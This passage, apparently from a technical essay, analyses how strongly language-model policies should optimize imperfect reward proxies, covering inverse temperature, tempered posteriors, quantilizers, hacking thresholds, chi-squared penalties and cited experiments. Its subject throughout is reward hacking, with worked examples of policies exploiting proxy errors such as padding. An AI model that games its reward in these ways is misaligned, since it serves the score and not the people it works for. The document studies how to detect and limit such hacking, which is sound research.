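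So for a preference reward, "β below one" can mean specifically that the policy is less selective than the raters. η = 1 gives the best predictions on average when the model and prior are right, but β = 1 isn't optimal in the same way, because a policy with β = 1 reproduces the raters' choices, including their mistakes. If the reward is right and the developers want the best answers, raising β increases the average reward as long as the scores of the policy's answers still vary.

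Published agreement rates suggest that β = 1 can be mild. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which pairs of raters agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons. If all comparisons were equally hard and raters chose independently, 68% agreement would mean that four in five raters prefer the better answer. Training would then multiply the policy's odds of giving that answer rather than the other by only four, and someone who trusts the majority would want a larger increase.

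The log-odds also combine how much better an answer is with how consistently people notice the difference. Wei and colleagues make this explicit by multiplying the reward by a separate number for how sharply users' choices depend on it. Suppose 99% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, but only 60% prefer one that avoids a subtle medical error. At β = 1, correct spelling multiplies the odds by 99, and avoiding the medical error multiplies them by 1.5. Changing β can't reverse this ordering, because it scales both log-odds by the same factor.

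Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, object to reading the raw score as the log-probability that an answer is good. Only differences between scores are log-odds, and adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They instead define "good" as preferred to a chosen reference answer, which makes the correct reward

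u(y) = log[1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r_ref)))]

where r_ref is the reference answer's score. Suppose one answer beats the reference answer 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and β = 1, training raises the odds of the second answer against the first by a factor of 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01. Both policies are legitimate posteriors, but for different events.

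Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to be helpful and harmless, using either raw or transformed rewards. When they combined the two goals, the policy trained on transformed rewards did better at every level of KL divergence from the reference policy, while the one trained on raw rewards got worse when it moved far from the reference. The transformation flattens differences among answers that already score well, which changing β alone cannot do. It also lets each criterion act like a separate observation. If the judgements are independent given the answer, adding the transformed rewards means conditioning on the answer being good by every criterion.

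The exponential policy depends on the distances between scores as well as their order, so two rewards with identical rankings can produce very different policies. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, which is true if the developers take the highest-scoring answer.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer optimizes softly using only the ranking of actions by expected reward. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. It samples from the top-ranked fraction q of the reference distribution. With q = 0.1, it samples from the best-scoring 10% of what the reference policy would do, and those actions keep their relative probabilities.

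No action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q. For any cost c(y) that is never negative, this gives

E_p[c] = Σ p(y) × c(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ ref(y) × c(y)

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the reference policy's expected cost, even if nobody knows what the cost is. *When to use quantilization* recounts Taylor's proof that, with this cap on every action, no other policy achieves a higher expected proxy reward. This is because the best one can do is give actions their maximum allowed probability, starting with the highest-scoring, until the total reaches 1.

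*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Picking the highest-scoring apple could mean getting the rotten one every time. If the heap has 1,000 apples, a 0.1-quantilizer picks the rotten one at most 1% of the time.

The three-answer example shows how the two methods differ. The table includes the exponential policy with the same average proxy reward as the 0.1-quantilizer.

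| Policy | Plain | Good | Padded | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Exponential, β = 2.4 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 1.10 | 0.39 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

The example suits the quantilizer because the misleading answers are rare and the good ones rank just below them. Even so, if q is small enough, the quantilizer selects only misleading answers. The exponential policy and the quantilizer differ more when the proxy has an extreme error. Suppose a bug gives one answer in a million a score of 20. At β = 1, the exponential policy produces that answer more than 99% of the time, while the 0.1-quantilizer produces it once in 100,000 samples.

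A quantilizer is Bayesian in one sense, since it conditions the reference policy on the event that the action is in the top fraction q. Korbak and colleagues describe the same kind of update for a model that must never curse, where every text gets a weight of 1 or 0. Tempering has no effect on these weights, because 1 and 0 stay the same when raised to any positive power η. Making the quantilizer softer requires conditioning on a different event, with a larger q.

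Quantilizing isn't a generalized Bayes update either, because it fails the batching test. Suppose two criteria agree on the score of every action. Quantilizing at 0.1 on one criterion and then on the other leaves the top 1% of the reference distribution, but quantilizing once on their sum leaves the top 10%. The results differ because quantilizing weights an action by how it ranks against the other actions the reference policy might take, whereas the generalized Bayes factor exp(−ηℓ) depends only on the candidate's own loss.

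How useful the cap is depends on how safe the reference policy is. If the reference policy padded half its answers, even a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could pad all of them. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One concern is that the caps multiply across choices. Quantilizing each of ten choices separately at q = 0.1 can make some sequences ten billion times as likely as under the reference policy.

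## What is known about the best inverse temperature for an imperfect reward

A proxy can closely match the true reward on ordinary answers and still have a hacking threshold. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers, where the proxy score is 60% true reward and 40% a feature that raters reward even though it does not improve the answer.

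| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Over the reference policy's answers, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.88. But the rare answer C has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward. As the inverse temperature increases, the exponential policy's expected true reward therefore rises at first and then falls.

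| β | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 29 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| no limit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 3.91 |

The true reward peaks near β = 29, and the policy is worse than the reference once β passes about 121. These values look large only because the proxy scores differ by at most 0.16.

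For any exponential policy, the effect of a small increase in β is

d E_β[true reward] / dβ = Cov_β(true reward, proxy reward)

where the average and the covariance are over the answers of the policy at β. Raising β helps as long as the two rewards are positively correlated among the answers the policy currently gives. In the example, a weakly optimized policy mostly chooses between A and B, which the proxy ranks correctly. By β = 29 it has almost stopped giving B, and the remaining choice is between A and C, which the proxy ranks wrongly. Labels on ordinary answers can therefore show whether a small positive β helps, but the best stopping point depends on answers that the reference policy seldom gives.

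### Whether there is a single threshold

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. It covers any family of policies, indexed by a strength θ, that meets these conditions:

- For any two strengths, the probability of an answer under the stronger policy, divided by its probability under the weaker one, rises strictly with the proxy score.
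- The derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ also rises strictly with the proxy score.
- The true reward is bounded and never negative.

The exponential policy meets the first two conditions, with β as the strength. So does best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. If u is the share of reference answers that score lower than a given answer, best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability density by n × u^(n−1). Best-of-n is therefore an exponential policy with log u as the reward and β = n − 1.

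The theorem leaves four possibilities, which Khalaf and colleagues call monotonic improvement, reward hacking (true reward rises and then falls), reward grokking (it falls and then rises) and immediate decline.

The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the proxy scores of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Raising β moves the mean to β and leaves the variance at 1, so this family meets the first two conditions. If answers with proxy score x have a true reward of 1 + sin x, which is bounded and never negative, the average true reward is 1 + 0.61 × sin β. This average rises until β is about 1.6, falls until β is about 4.7, and keeps oscillating as β grows.

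The conclusion does hold for exponential policies and best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Gans's example meets this condition, since the true reward goes from 0.6 to 0.9 to 0.4 as the proxy score increases. The condition is plausible for a proxy that is right about most answers and fails only at the highest scores. But it applies to one prompt at a time, and developers usually use the same β for all prompts. The average curve across prompts can change direction several times even if the curve for each prompt does so only once.

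### A proxy for which every positive β hurts

Khalaf and colleagues predict which of the four patterns will occur based on whether true reward rises or falls with the proxy score at each end of the scale. The low end is a poor guide because optimization starts from the reference policy, not from the lowest-scoring answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows this in a model with five outputs.

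In this model, half of the reference policy's outputs have a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives them its highest score, 0.90. The proxy is exactly right about three of the other four outputs and off by 0.05 on the fourth. True reward therefore rises with the proxy score until the highest score, where it drops to 0. By the rule of Khalaf and colleagues, the average true reward should improve at first as β increases from 0. Instead, it falls from 0.31 at β = 0 to 0.20 at β = 5, and approaches zero as β increases further. The covariance is already negative under the reference policy, so every positive β lowers the average true reward. The best β is about −5, which raises the average to 0.41 by favoring outputs with lower proxy scores.

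Wahi also gives the same five outputs a different proxy, whose large errors are on two rare outputs. With this proxy, the true reward rises to 0.67 near β = 6, then falls to 0.40 at β = 20. Best-of-n peaks slightly higher, at 0.68. The exponential policy gets the most proxy reward for a given KL divergence, but not necessarily the most true reward, as the comparison with quantilizers also showed.

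### Finding the threshold from labelled answers

Khalaf and colleagues use their theorem to justify an algorithm called HedgeTune, which looks for the turning point directly. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores:

1. Replace each proxy score by its percentile among the sampled answers.
2. For a candidate strength, reweight the sample to match what the policy would produce at that strength.
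3. Estimate the slope of the average true reward. For an exponential policy on the percentiles, this is the covariance given above.
4. Search for the strength at which the slope is zero.

Developers can calibrate once and reuse the result instead of training a separate model for each β. This calibration is the counterpart of SafeBayes, which chooses η by its performance on observed outcomes. If the slope is zero at several strengths, the algorithm might return one that is not the best, so checking the whole curve would be prudent.

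Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small language model. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. They then compared ordinary best-of-n with a soft version, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(β × score). When the reversal covered only the top 5% of answers, the soft version with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

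They also trained proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. A larger reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied the preferences and served as the true reward. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When hacking appeared, tuning β recovered the peak of the curve. When the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best β was zero, since they did not consider negative values.

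These experiments had far more labels than a developer paying human experts could afford. A small sample is most likely to miss the errors that determine the threshold. In Gans's example, a sample of 50 reference answers has a 36% chance of not containing answer C. The reward ranks the other two answers correctly, so if C is missing, the tuned β would have no upper limit and the resulting policy would give answer C almost every time.

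### Tempering the reference policy as well

In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues add a second adjustable exponent. Their policy is

policy(y) ∝ ref(y)^α × exp(β × r(y))

At α = 1 this is the usual exponential policy. A larger α favours answers that already have high probability under the reference policy, and at α = 0 those probabilities have no effect. The weight β can also be negative. The calibration procedure starts from equal weights and repeatedly adjusts α and β to increase the average true reward on labelled examples, with an optional penalty on large weights.

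The first test used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures, with LLaVA-1.5-7B as the reference model. The proxies were artificial and varied in accuracy; they were calibrated on 200 questions and tested on the other 4,041. The reference model alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampling an answer and 66.1% when always giving its most likely one. Good proxies improved on these results, with the best α close to zero. As the proxy got worse, a method restricted to α = 1 and nonnegative β fell back to the reference model, and β reached zero when the proxy's accuracy dropped to about 40%.

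Guessing would also be right about 40% of the time on these questions. A proxy that does worse than guessing therefore contains information about which answers are wrong, and a negative β uses it. With very inaccurate proxies, the unrestricted method did better than the reference model alone. A systematically biased score could realistically do worse than guessing, but a developer would need labels to know that the sign of β should change.

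A second experiment combined four small language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One model proposed up to 200 solutions, and the method scored each solution by a weighted sum of the average log-probabilities that the four models gave it. The weights again came from 200 labelled problems.

| Model proposing solutions | One sample | Weighted, sampled | Weighted, highest score | Best best-of-n baseline |
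|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

The gains over the best baseline are modest, and the strongest model shows none. Taking the solution with the highest weighted score beat sampling in every row. Wang and colleagues explain this with a model of yes-or-no questions in which each score's log-odds for the correct answer are normally distributed across questions. Suppose the combined log-odds have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Sampling an answer with these odds is right about 70% of the time, while always choosing the favoured answer is right 84% of the time. Multiplying all the weights by a larger number brings the accuracy of sampling closer to 84%.

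In this model, a score's unreliability affects how much weight it should get relative to the other scores. That unreliability gives no reason to keep the overall strength of optimization low, so no finite strength is best.

### Measured over-optimization curves

In early experiments on over-optimization, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxies on its preferences. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gain in gold reward was close to

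gain = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and a and b are constants that vary smoothly with the size of the proxy model. The curve peaks when log d = a/b − 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. It halved the typical fitting error of a quadratic curve.

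Gao and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. In their setup, stopping an unpenalized run at the same divergence would have worked about as well, because the benefit came from limiting how far the policy moved.

More recent curves use answer correctness as the true reward. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied best-of-n to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with up to 512 candidate answers. They compared selecting answers by a reward model's score with selecting them by that score minus an estimate of its uncertainty. For the estimate, they trained a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. Large prediction errors indicate answers unlike those the network was trained on. Each cell below gives the accuracy at the best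 n, then at n = 512.

| Task | Reward model | Reward minus uncertainty | Uncertainty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Strong selection by the reward model alone hurt performance on all three tasks, severely so on BigBench-Hard. Subtracting the uncertainty nearly removed the decline on GSM8K, the task whose training problems Yu and colleagues used to train the small network. It also raised the peak by changing the ranking of answers, which choosing a better n for the original score could not do. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer worked best, so this reward model was probably a poor guide there.

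### More preference data and the best KL budget

A proxy fitted to more comparisons should tolerate stronger optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much stronger. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Developers have M pairwise comparisons, and any given answer is relevant to a prompt with probability p. If the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

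σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

One limit arises because a small KL divergence restricts how selective the policy can be. The other arises because the comparisons cover at most 2M answers. On average, the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among them, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws. Aouad and colleagues construct comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this bound. They conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimization.

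For example, raising pM from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raises the limit set by the data from 9.9 to 14.5. If proxy scores are normally distributed with a fixed variance, the KL divergence of the exponential policy is proportional to β², so β should rise by only about 21%. In standard Bayes, a hundred times as much data would multiply the expected log-likelihood differences by 100.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted both best-of-n and exponential policies. But in both the theory and the experiments, the labels come from the true reward, sometimes with random noise. More comparisons can correct the error from such labels, but they would not correct a preference for padding that all the raters share. The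 formula therefore gives no reason to raise β when the remaining error is a shared bias like this.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can allow very large changes to the probabilities of rare answers, because KL divergence is an average. Whether this matters depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can be. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as the true reward plus an error and study the error's tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than exp(−tx) for every t > 0.

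Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x², for x of at least 1. A policy that raises the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred adds more than 10 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. It could make the same gain by producing errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, with a KL divergence of 0.00015. The policy changes so little that true reward hardly changes. If the proxy scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 would need a KL divergence of at least 50.

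For a heavy-tailed proxy, the total of ref × exp(β × r) is infinite for every positive β, however small, so the exponential policy exists only at β = 0. Real language models have a finite number of possible answers, so the policy always exists for them, but a few extreme scores can still dominate it. Capping the scores addresses this more directly than lowering β, and HedgeTune's conversion of scores to percentiles has that effect.

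In the opposite case, the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β increases. Such a proxy has no hacking threshold, even if its errors are large. They prove similar results for policies that condition on a high proxy score, as a quantilizer does. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also find that the tail of the error determines whether excessive optimization is useless or harmful.

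Kwa and colleagues then looked at the scores of two open reward models. The distributions were mostly close to normal, although the result was ambiguous for one model on random text. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. The best one they found was very improbable, so a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, and it would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. These results suggest the errors are light-tailed, at least in these models.

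Independence is harder to accept, because in the examples of padding and answer C, the proxy's largest errors are on the worst answers. Kwa and colleagues agree that errors in practice are probably not independent of true reward. Without independence, their theorem on unlimited improvement no longer applies, and a hacking threshold can exist even though all the scores are bounded.

### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

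The chi-squared divergence is the average of (p/ref − 1)² over the reference policy's answers. It penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers far more than KL does. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a KL divergence of 0.08 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that optimizing a proxy with a suitable chi-squared penalty improves the true reward. For a single choice of answer, a short calculation shows why. Measure both rewards from their reference averages, in reference standard deviations, and let ρ be their correlation, assumed positive. The proxy then equals ρ × (true reward) plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². No policy can change the average of this remainder by more than √((1 − ρ²) × χ²), so

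true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

In Gans's example, the bound guarantees an average true reward of at least 0.80 at β = 10, where the actual value is 0.82. At β = 100, it guarantees at least 0.78, which is almost exactly the actual value. In the limit of infinite β, the policy always gives answer C, χ² is 49, and the bound guarantees nothing.

The bound depends only on the correlation under the reference policy, which developers can estimate by labelling ordinary answers. An estimate from a small sample can still be wrong, and the guarantee does not apply to Wahi's overrated common answer because the correlation there is negative. Under a chi-squared penalty, the best policy also multiplies each reference probability by a linear function of the reward, cut off at zero, instead of an exponential one. The formula that links soft optimization to tempering therefore no longer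 holds.

For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the situations an agent reaches as well as the actions it takes there. Small changes in behaviour can lead to very different situations, and a penalty on actions alone may miss that difference. In several environments designed to allow reward hacking, the chi-squared version of this penalty often led to more true reward than the KL version and was less sensitive to the penalty's strength. When the researchers penalized actions alone, they struggled to find a strength that prevented hacking and still allowed a worthwhile improvement.

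### Setting β in practice

Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust the penalty during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. This avoids the problem of units, because rescaling the rewards does not change the best policy at a given KL divergence. But developers still have to choose the target. In Gans's example, the best target is 0.6, and at 1.1 the policy is no better than the reference. Khalaf and colleagues suggest an ordinary search over settings when the true reward is not directly available. That search still needs evidence of quality other than the proxy, such as human preferences, because the proxy reward keeps rising past the threshold.

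Developers can also spend their labels on correcting the proxy. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, compare a policy optimized against a corrected proxy with the policy that the true reward would produce at the same β. They prove that the shortfall, measured by true reward minus the KL penalty, is at most

(β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the remaining error

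The variance is over the answers chosen for labelling. The coverage factor is large if optimization could make some answers much more common than they were among the labelled answers. For a given error and coverage, a lower β gives a smaller bound. But the ideal policy used for comparison also changes with β, so the bound doesn't determine the best β.

They recommend labelling answers from a policy already optimized against the uncorrected proxy, with extra weight on its rarer answers. For example, suppose 1,000 equally likely bad answers together make up 0.1% of the reference policy's answers, the proxy overrates all of them, and each label corrects only the labelled answer. Under strong optimization, about 20,000 labels chosen this way have a 95% chance of covering every bad answer, while 1.8 million labels on answers sampled from the reference policy would very probably miss at least a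 dozen. In experiments on clinical notes and on a task designed to reward flattery, correcting the proxy with labels on ordinary answers did not reduce reward hacking, but labels chosen by their method did.

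## Whether the case for tempering carries over to imperfect rewards

Lowering β helps with some imperfect proxies and hurts with others. The statistical case for tempering might still supply a general reason to lean towards a lower β. Written out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A tempered posterior and a reward-optimized policy share a form, with β in the place of η.
2. Lowering η helps when a wrong model overstates the evidence.
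3. An imperfect proxy reward overstates its evidence in the same way.
4. Developers with an imperfect proxy reward should therefore lower β.

### The shared form and the direction of the correction

The algebra fully supports the claim about form. But any trade-off between an average score and a KL penalty produces the same exponential, whatever the score measures, so one can object that the algebra proves too little. The best reply is that many Gibbs posteriors are no closer to being beliefs than a policy is. McAlinn and Takanashi treat η in a decision posterior as part of the decision problem, so the analyst has to calibrate it and can't read it off a probability model. The same is true of β, at least for a hand-written reward. The shared form therefore supports calibrating β, which could mean raising it.

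The premise about lowering η is true only because it is limited to models that overstate the evidence. A wrong model can also understate the evidence, as cold posteriors showed, and there is another example in reinforcement learning. In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that Bayesian versions of this method performed better at temperatures below one, even on Deep Sea, a task that tests exploration, where extra uncertainty ought to be useful. The likelihood assumed normally distributed errors, which is probably wrong on many benchmarks, according to the paper. Anyone who weakened the update because the model was wrong would have moved the temperature in the wrong direction.

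### What a proxy reward can overstate

A proxy fitted to few comparisons can imply a stronger preference than the evidence supports. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B in 9 of 10 comparisons, and C to D in 900 of 1,000. A Bradley–Terry fit gives both pairs the same difference in reward, log 9, or 2.20. With a flat prior on the share of raters who prefer A, the posterior mean is 10/12, and its log-odds are only 1.61. To be more cautious, developers could halve β or raise the likelihood of the comparisons to the power 0.5. The table compares these two methods.

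| Comparisons won | Fitted difference | Effect on log-odds with β = 0.5 | Bayesian estimate, η = 1 | Bayesian estimate, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.30 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 2.19 | 2.18 |

Tempering the comparisons mostly affects the score with little evidence behind it. Lowering β shrinks both scores equally, because the number of comparisons behind each score is no longer available when the policy is optimized. So an analyst who accepts the statistical argument should temper the comparisons while fitting the reward, which is different from lowering β.

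In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) weaken the evidence at this stage. Their robot arm carries a cup and learns a person's preferences from demonstrations. Its cost functions can include efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. The robot assumes that people choose movements with probability proportional to exp(−c × cost), and infers c together with the cost function. A low c means that the cost function explains the person's behaviour poorly. In one test, the demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which none of the robot's cost functions could express. The robot's belief stayed spread almost evenly over the cost functions, with c at its lowest values. A robot in this state can still fully optimize its expected cost, but that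 expectation depends mostly on its prior.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing hypothesis for ordinary noise if one of its wrong hypotheses fits fairly well. A taste for padding shared by raters is even harder to detect, because a reward for padding would explain their choices very well. If 900 of 1,000 raters make the same mistake, tempering the comparisons barely changes the score.

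It is hard to say in general how much a wrong model of human behaviour distorts the reward inferred from it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. Under an extra condition on the shape of human behaviour, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The paper's experiments were more encouraging than its worst case, since more accurate models consistently led to more accurate rewards.

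### The likeness to hypercompression

The closest statistical parallel to reward hacking is hypercompression, in which a mixture of bad curves achieved an excellent log-loss but a poor squared error. In both cases, doing well on the scored loss causes failure on the loss people care about. People can't detect this failure from the score, because the score keeps improving. The remedy is to use a measure closer to the real goal to choose the strength of the update.

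The two failures have different mechanisms, though. A mixture can score better on log-loss because of a property that none of its members has. A policy's expected reward is an average over its answers, so mixing answers never raises the proxy reward above that of the best one. Standard Bayes recovered in the regression once its posterior concentrated, but a hacked policy gets worse as it concentrates on the answers with the highest proxy scores. The parallel therefore supports checking β against true outcomes, but not the claim that a proxy overstates its evidence "in the same way".

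### Noise that is the same for every answer

A Gaussian example gives the argument its best chance. Suppose the true rewards of the reference policy's answers are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds independent normal noise with standard deviation s. For an answer with proxy score r, the expected true reward is

ρ × r, where ρ = 1/(1 + s²)

The reliability ρ is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true reward. When s = 1, ρ is 1/2, so an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected true reward of 1.

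Now suppose the developers value closeness to the reference policy for its own sake, perhaps because it keeps the answers varied, and would give up half a unit of true reward to avoid one unit of KL divergence. With a perfect proxy, they would set β = 2. With the noisy proxy, their best estimate of the true reward is ρ × r, so they should multiply β by ρ, which gives β = 1.

| β | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL from reference | True reward minus half the KL |
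|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 | −4 |

This is a valid reason to lower β, and it also determines by how much. But the true reward in the table keeps rising as β increases, so going from β = 2 to β = 1 improves the compromise but halves the true reward. If the developers added the penalty only because they distrusted the proxy, and had no independent reason to stay near the reference policy, then noise of this kind would give them no reason to keep the penalty.

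Multiplying r by ρ does not change an outright maximizer's choice either, because the same answer still ranks highest. It changes only the maximizer's forecast of the true reward. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has a proxy score of about 3.5 and a true reward of about 1.8.

### Noise that differs between answers

The reliability of scores usually varies between answers. Suppose one answer scores 2 with a noise deviation of 1, and another scores 5 with a noise deviation of 3. Their expected true rewards are 1.0 and 0.5, so the lower-scoring answer is better. At β = 1, the policy multiplies the odds of the worse answer against the better one by about 20. At β = 0.1 the factor is 1.35, and it stays above one for every positive β. A negative β, which Wang and colleagues allow for badly misaligned proxies, would shift the odds toward the better answer in this pair, but toward the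 worse one whenever two answers are equally reliable.

The developers can avoid this problem by shrinking each score according to its reliability before optimizing. Suppose the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 1 for half of the reference policy's answers and 3 for the other half. At β = 1, the exponential policy takes 98% of its answers from the unreliable half, and its average true reward is 1.0. Optimizing the shrunken scores to the same KL divergence from the reference gives a policy that takes 98% of its answers from the reliable half and has an average true reward of 2.2.

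*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) similarly adjusts rewards for individual actions. The method trains several estimates of each action's value and gives an action less weight when the estimates disagree or when the annotators do. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in tests that included grid worlds and simulated robots, with artificial annotators. The method assumes that the average size of the proxy's error has an upper bound that grows with both kinds of disagreement. This is plausible for unfamiliar actions, but if raters all like padding, they will agree with one another and the method would treat their shared mistake as reliable.

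Yu and colleagues also change the ranking, by subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from each score. They prove in a simplified model that a well-chosen correction beats ordinary best-of-n. In all these cases, knowing which scores are unreliable helps more than lowering β overall.

### Calibrated beliefs and missing hypotheses

This suggests a more radical reply to the case for softness. If developers can work out every answer's expected true reward, they should choose the answer where it is highest, since any softening would reduce it. When their beliefs are right, the answer they choose will on average be as good as they expected, because the expectation already allows for the noise that raised its score.

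The reply depends on the agent's beliefs about the actions the maximizer selects. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, whose true values are again normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent believes that the noise in every score has a standard deviation of 1, but for ten of the actions it is actually 10. One of those ten then has the highest score about 98% of the time.

| Method | Average true value |
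|---|---|
| Maximize, with correct beliefs about the noise | 2.3 |
| Maximize, with the wrong beliefs | 0.2 |
| Pick at random from the 100 highest scores | 1.2 |
| Exponential policy on the raw scores, best β | about 0.3 |

The agent with wrong beliefs expects a value of 7.7 and gets 0.2. Its estimate of expected true value is another proxy, and maximizing that estimate favors actions whose value it overestimates. Adding beliefs about how wrong its beliefs might be could help, but the agent would still be maximizing an estimate. Picking from the top 100 actions does much better because only about 4% of them have unreliable scores. The exponential policy gains little from a lower β because it responds to the size of the extreme scores as well as their rank. Wrong beliefs can therefore justify soft optimization without justifying the exponential policy.

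Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) explains why uncertainty about the goal does not remove the problem. Averaging several flawed reward functions produces another flawed reward function. Including the true function with a decent weight does not guarantee that the chosen plan will score well on it. Suppose its weight is 0.3. A plan that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others averages 0.7, so the maximizer chooses it over a plan that scores 0.6 on every function.

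Demski's other concern is that the true reward function may not be among the hypotheses. Bayesian guarantees often assume that it is, and without that assumption beliefs may never settle, like the posterior for a fair coin when the only candidate probabilities of heads are 0.2 and 0.8. Demski suggests asking for calibration instead, meaning that past errors should show no pattern that could be used to correct the estimates. Calibration works well for errors the agent has seen many times, but it has rarely or never seen extreme actions.

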